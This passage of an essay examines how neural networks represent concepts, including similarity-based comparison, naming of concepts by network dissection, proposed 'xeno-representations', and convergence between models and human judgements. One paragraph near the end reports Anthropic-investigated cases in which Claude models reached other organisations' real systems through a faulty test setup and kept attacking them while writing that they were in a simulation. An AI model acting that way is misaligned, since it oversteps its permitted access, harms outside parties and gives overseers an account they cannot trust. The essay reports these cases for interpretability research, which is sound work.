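Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell replied in 2000 by comparing distances within each network instead of coordinates across networks. Suppose one network has two units and gives lemons the vector (0, 0), oranges (0, 3) and bread (4, 0). Another has three units and gives them (1, 1, 1), (7, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 9). The coordinates cannot be matched directly because the second network has more of them. But the distances for lemon–orange, lemon–bread and orange–bread are 3, 4 and 5 in the first network and 6, 8 and 10 in the second, so the two sets of distances are perfectly correlated. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks on the same categorisation task with different input encodings and different numbers of hidden units, and found that the networks arrived at similar representations by this measure. Townsend (2023) later extended the method to test Churchland's account, among others.

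Comparing distances removes the need for matching axes, and it suits Gärdenfors's theory, in which distances matter more than the axes within a domain. But matching distances don't show that two networks represent the same qualities. Suppose one network stores only the redness of fruit and another only the sweetness, and the test uses four fruits with the values 1, 2, 4 and 8 on both. The distances match perfectly because each fruit's redness happens to equal its sweetness. Adding a cranberry, which is red and sour, would reveal the difference. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that researchers can draw wrong conclusions about mechanism from such comparisons, and that this could explain contradictory findings about how closely image networks resemble primate vision. Researchers also haven't agreed on how to make the comparison. According to The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, the literature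 is full of competing measures, and researchers still don't know what makes two neural systems alike.

Another of Fodor and Lepore's arguments bears more on the practical use of these maps. Any two things are similar in some respect, and which respect can matter a great deal. Being comatose is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is only comatose. A landscape with a hungry tiger in it may look much like one without, and telling them apart is part of what cognition is for. A network's distances can correlate highly with people's even when the two differ in an important way like this. For example, a model's region for harmless requests could agree with ours on nearly every request anyone has tested and still include a few dangerous ones.

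### Planes and shiny tubes

Researchers may misname a single concept even when they are not comparing whole spaces. An image network trained to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars seemed to develop a detector for airplanes, although its training labels did not include them. Räz accepts such results as evidence that networks learn relations between concepts, and not just which pictures go with which label. But he doubts that current methods can reliably identify which concepts a network has learned.

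The airplane result came from network dissection, which finds the part of a picture that activates a neuron most and compares it with parts that another program has labelled. That program has a fixed list of labels, so if the right concept is not on the list, even the best match is wrong. A person looking at the pictures can think of more concepts, but may see a plane where the network responds to "a shiny tube with horizontal bars". Räz connects this with Quine's indeterminacy of reference, the problem that the same evidence fits several accounts of what a word refers to.

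Concept activation vectors are built from examples the user chooses. If every picture of a plane also contains sky, the resulting vector may stand for sky. The user can in principle add any number of varied examples, but even a well-chosen set fits more than one concept. The method also finds only concepts that a flat boundary can separate.

Children learn words from a few examples, even though those examples fit many possible meanings. On Gärdenfors's account, they can do this because they already perceive the world along certain dimensions, which the teacher presumably shares. A researcher cannot assume that a network shares them, so this underdetermination is more serious for networks than for children.

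One of Räz's remedies is to combine methods that have different weaknesses. Feature visualisation, for instance, creates artificial images that strongly excite a neuron. It can get stuck on a misleading image, but unlike a concept activation vector it needs no set of examples, so agreement between the two should raise our confidence. Räz takes the idea from population biology, where researchers check whether several imperfect models make the same prediction, and he grants that agreement is only as good as the methods that produce it. The same person also usually names the result of each method, a shared weakness that Räz does not dwell on.

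He also suggests creating artificial pictures with labels for intermediate things such as body parts and textures. This looks more promising because artificial pictures can separate features that usually occur together in photographs. If a neuron responds to a steel pipe and ignores a wooden biplane, "shiny tube" is a better name for it than "plane". But somebody has to choose which intermediate things to label, and they can only distinguish between alternatives they have thought of.

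Finally, Räz suggests studying all the concepts in a layer together. He calls this set a "conceptual space", though he does not mean a space with quality dimensions and distances. His example is work by Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues on colour words. They treat a language's colour terms as a compromise between describing colours accurately and keeping the system simple, and the divisions they derive closely match those of real languages. As the number of terms changes, the boundaries of all the terms shift. If networks make a similar compromise, we cannot fully understand a network's concept of a cat without knowing its other concepts. Räz says we lack methods for studying whole sets of concepts, and researchers dispute whether the theory behind the colour study applies to neural networks.

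A conceptual space in Gärdenfors's sense would narrow down the alternatives further, because it predicts which things fit a concept better than others, as well as which things fall under it. "Plane" and "shiny tube" may both fit a hundred airport photographs, but the two concepts give different rankings of a glider, a submarine and a drainpipe. Each such ranking can rule out some concepts, though no number of them will leave exactly one.

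### Distinctions without a human concept

Räz sets aside the possibility that a network represents something people cannot grasp, but Pierucci and colleagues study it. They use "xeno-representation" for a structure that a model represents and uses but for which no adequate human concept exists. Their September 2026 paper gives a mathematical argument about possible distinctions and proposes a way to find actual ones.

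The mathematical argument relies on counting properties. A network with three units, each either on or off, has 2³ = 8 possible states. If a property is any set of states, such as "the states in which the first unit is on", there are 2⁸ = 256 properties. Now suppose activity values can be any real numbers, so there are infinitely many states. Every description is a finite string of symbols, and one could arrange all such strings in an endless list. Cantor proved that there are too many sets of states to fit in any such list. Some properties therefore have no finite description.

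Actual networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have finitely many states, and one could describe any property by listing the states that have it. For a large network, most such lists would be too long to write out. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this and add that most of these properties are arbitrary groupings that no model uses.

We learn very little about language models from this counting argument, because it applies equally to familiar things. The colour spindle contains infinitely many points, so some sets of colours have no finite description, even though we can see every colour in them. The same is true of some convex regions, because a disc's radius can be any real number and most real numbers have no finite description. But we can always describe a disc that is as close as we like, so nobody needs the exact radius. The important question is whether training produces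 distinctions that people cannot describe even approximately, and counting cannot answer it.

Pierucci and colleagues distinguish identifying a representation, which means locating it and getting stable effects from interventions on it, from interpreting it in human terms. A structure is a candidate xeno-representation if researchers can repeatedly identify it but every attempt to describe its meaning gives weak or unstable results.

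Pierucci and colleagues give only hypothetical examples. In one, a single feature responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late branch that changes the result of a program. A person might call this "violated expectation", but the feature could be responding to a more exact relation that we have no word for. They argue that researchers have mostly looked for concepts they could already name, which is a good reason not to treat the lack of known cases as evidence that there are none.

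It is harder to show that a failure to interpret something is permanent. The Othello model seemed to represent the board poorly until somebody thought of describing the pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Llama uses circles to add numbers, which is not how people learn to add, but researchers can describe these circles completely in ordinary mathematics. So a structure can be strange and still be describable in human concepts, and past failures to describe it don't prove that the next attempt will fail.

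A concept that nobody has thought of yet may be as much of a safety problem as one that nobody could think of. Evaluators test for deception or power-seeking because they know how to define these, but a model might act on a distinction they haven't defined. Pierucci and colleagues discuss several cases, investigated by Anthropic, in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup let them reach other organisations' real systems. One model kept writing that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence against this, and making it clearer that the environment was real did not reliably stop its attacks. Anthropic warned against inferring what the model believed from what it wrote. As Pierucci and colleagues say, this is not evidence of a xeno-representation, but it shows that a familiar word such as "believes" can be a poor description of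 what causes a model's actions.

### How much do models and people share?

Language models match human ratings of emotion, and there is also a good deal of evidence that they organise everyday objects much as people do. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave models a reverse dictionary task. The model first sees some correct pairs of descriptions and words for other concepts. It then reads a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and has to supply the word. Llama 3 70B gave exactly the right word 79.5 per cent of the time after one example pair and 89.5 per cent after 24.

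They then used the model's internal representation of each description to predict human judgements, and compared it with FastText, an older set of word embeddings.

| Test | Llama 3 70B | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's ratings of how similar two concepts are | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Choosing the same odd one out of three as people (%) | 52.4 | 43.5 |
| Sorting objects into people's categories by nearest prototype (%) | 90.6 | 77.9 |

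On the odd-one-out test, chance is a third, and people's agreement with one another sets a ceiling of about 68 per cent. The model's score was a little over halfway between the two. Xu and colleagues also predicted people's ratings on particular scales, such as how fast or large an animal is. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings was above 0.5 for 48 of the 52 combinations of category and scale.

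This is strong evidence against the idea that a language model's concepts are mostly alien, at least for common objects. But the reverse dictionary task requires the model to turn a description into a human word, which is where human concepts should be most prominent. Xu and colleagues note that models do not necessarily use these representations when they write ordinary text.

The model did worst when people based their choice on colour or texture, and its representations captured colour least well, followed by texture and shape. A model trained only on text thus seems to match people fairly well on what kind of thing an object is, but less well on the perceptual domains that psychologists have mapped best. Xu and colleagues compare this with people blind from birth, who learn about colours mainly by inference and differ from sighted people in what they know about them.

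If independently trained models converge on the same representations, we have more reason to expect a common structure that people might share. Xu and colleagues compared 67 models by correlating their distances between concepts. The models that did well on the reverse dictionary task resembled one another, while the weak ones differed both from them and from each other. Models that agreed more closely with Llama 3 70B also tended to have higher average accuracy on other language and reasoning tasks, with a correlation of 0.83.

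These results fit the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Minyoung Huh and colleagues, which holds that as models become more capable, they approach a shared statistical picture of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. Pierucci and colleagues cite a challenge from Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić, who found that larger models can look more alike than they are unless the similarity measures account for size. After this correction, the evidence for overall convergence was much weaker, but models still tended to represent the same things as close neighbours. The same problem may affect Xu and colleagues' comparison, since their better-performing models were generally larger.

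Two models could both place lemons next to oranges and rolls next to bread, yet differ on whether fruit is closer to bread or to cheese. Matching neighbours is often enough for sorting things into categories, but a dimension of a conceptual space, such as sweetness, also has to put distant foods in the right order. Even complete convergence would not show that people can understand what the models have in common, because the models could share a distinction that no person makes.

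### Some dimensions, though not necessarily ours

Gärdenfors allowed different thinkers to have different dimensions. For example, he extended the conceptual level to birds, many of which have four kinds of colour receptor where people have three. A network fits the general framework if a small number of dimensions, grouped into domains, account for what it treats as similar and how it responds. The claim that these dimensions are the ones psychologists have found in people, such as hue and sweetness, is an additional hypothesis.

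Evidence can count against the additional hypothesis without counting against the framework. A text model's poor grasp of colour suggests that its space differs from ours, not that it has no space. Xu and colleagues' results support a resemblance to human concepts, but they do not show that a few dimensions can capture it. The framework would fail for a network whose similarities could be described only with thousands of dimensions that did not form groups, even if the network agreed with people about the similarity of every pair of objects.

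If researchers give up human dimensions, they can no longer use people's ratings to check whether they have found the right space, and the dimensions they find do not come with names. Scholz considers whether unnamed dimensions are still useful. He describes a method that replaces several correlated dimensions with one weighted sum. For strawberries, sweetness, colour and size might combine into a dimension we would call ripeness. For human flourishing, a sum of wealth, education and urbanisation might have no natural name, but a reader can still look up how much each part contributes. Scholz thinks such a dimension does not harm an explanation. He is less optimistic about a sum of raw signals from smell receptors, because the parts have no names either.

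Trained networks have usually resembled the smell receptors more than the strawberries, in that their dimensions have been hard to name. This will improve if most neurons turn out to be readable, because an unnamed dimension would then be a weighted sum of named parts. Smell also gives some grounds for hope, because a map of odours can be useful before anyone has named its axes. Pierucci and colleagues cite a learned map that preserves how similar smells seem to people and predicts neural and behavioural responses in distantly related species.

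People can also learn new dimensions, as phonetics students do when they learn to read a vowel's formants off a chart. Researchers could try to teach people an unnamed dimension from a network by showing them a few dozen inputs ordered along it and asking them to place new ones. If people learn to do this and can then predict the model's answers, they have acquired the concept. If nobody can learn to use the dimension after long practice, but it keeps predicting the model's behaviour, it would be a much better candidate for a xeno-representation than any of the hypothetical ones.
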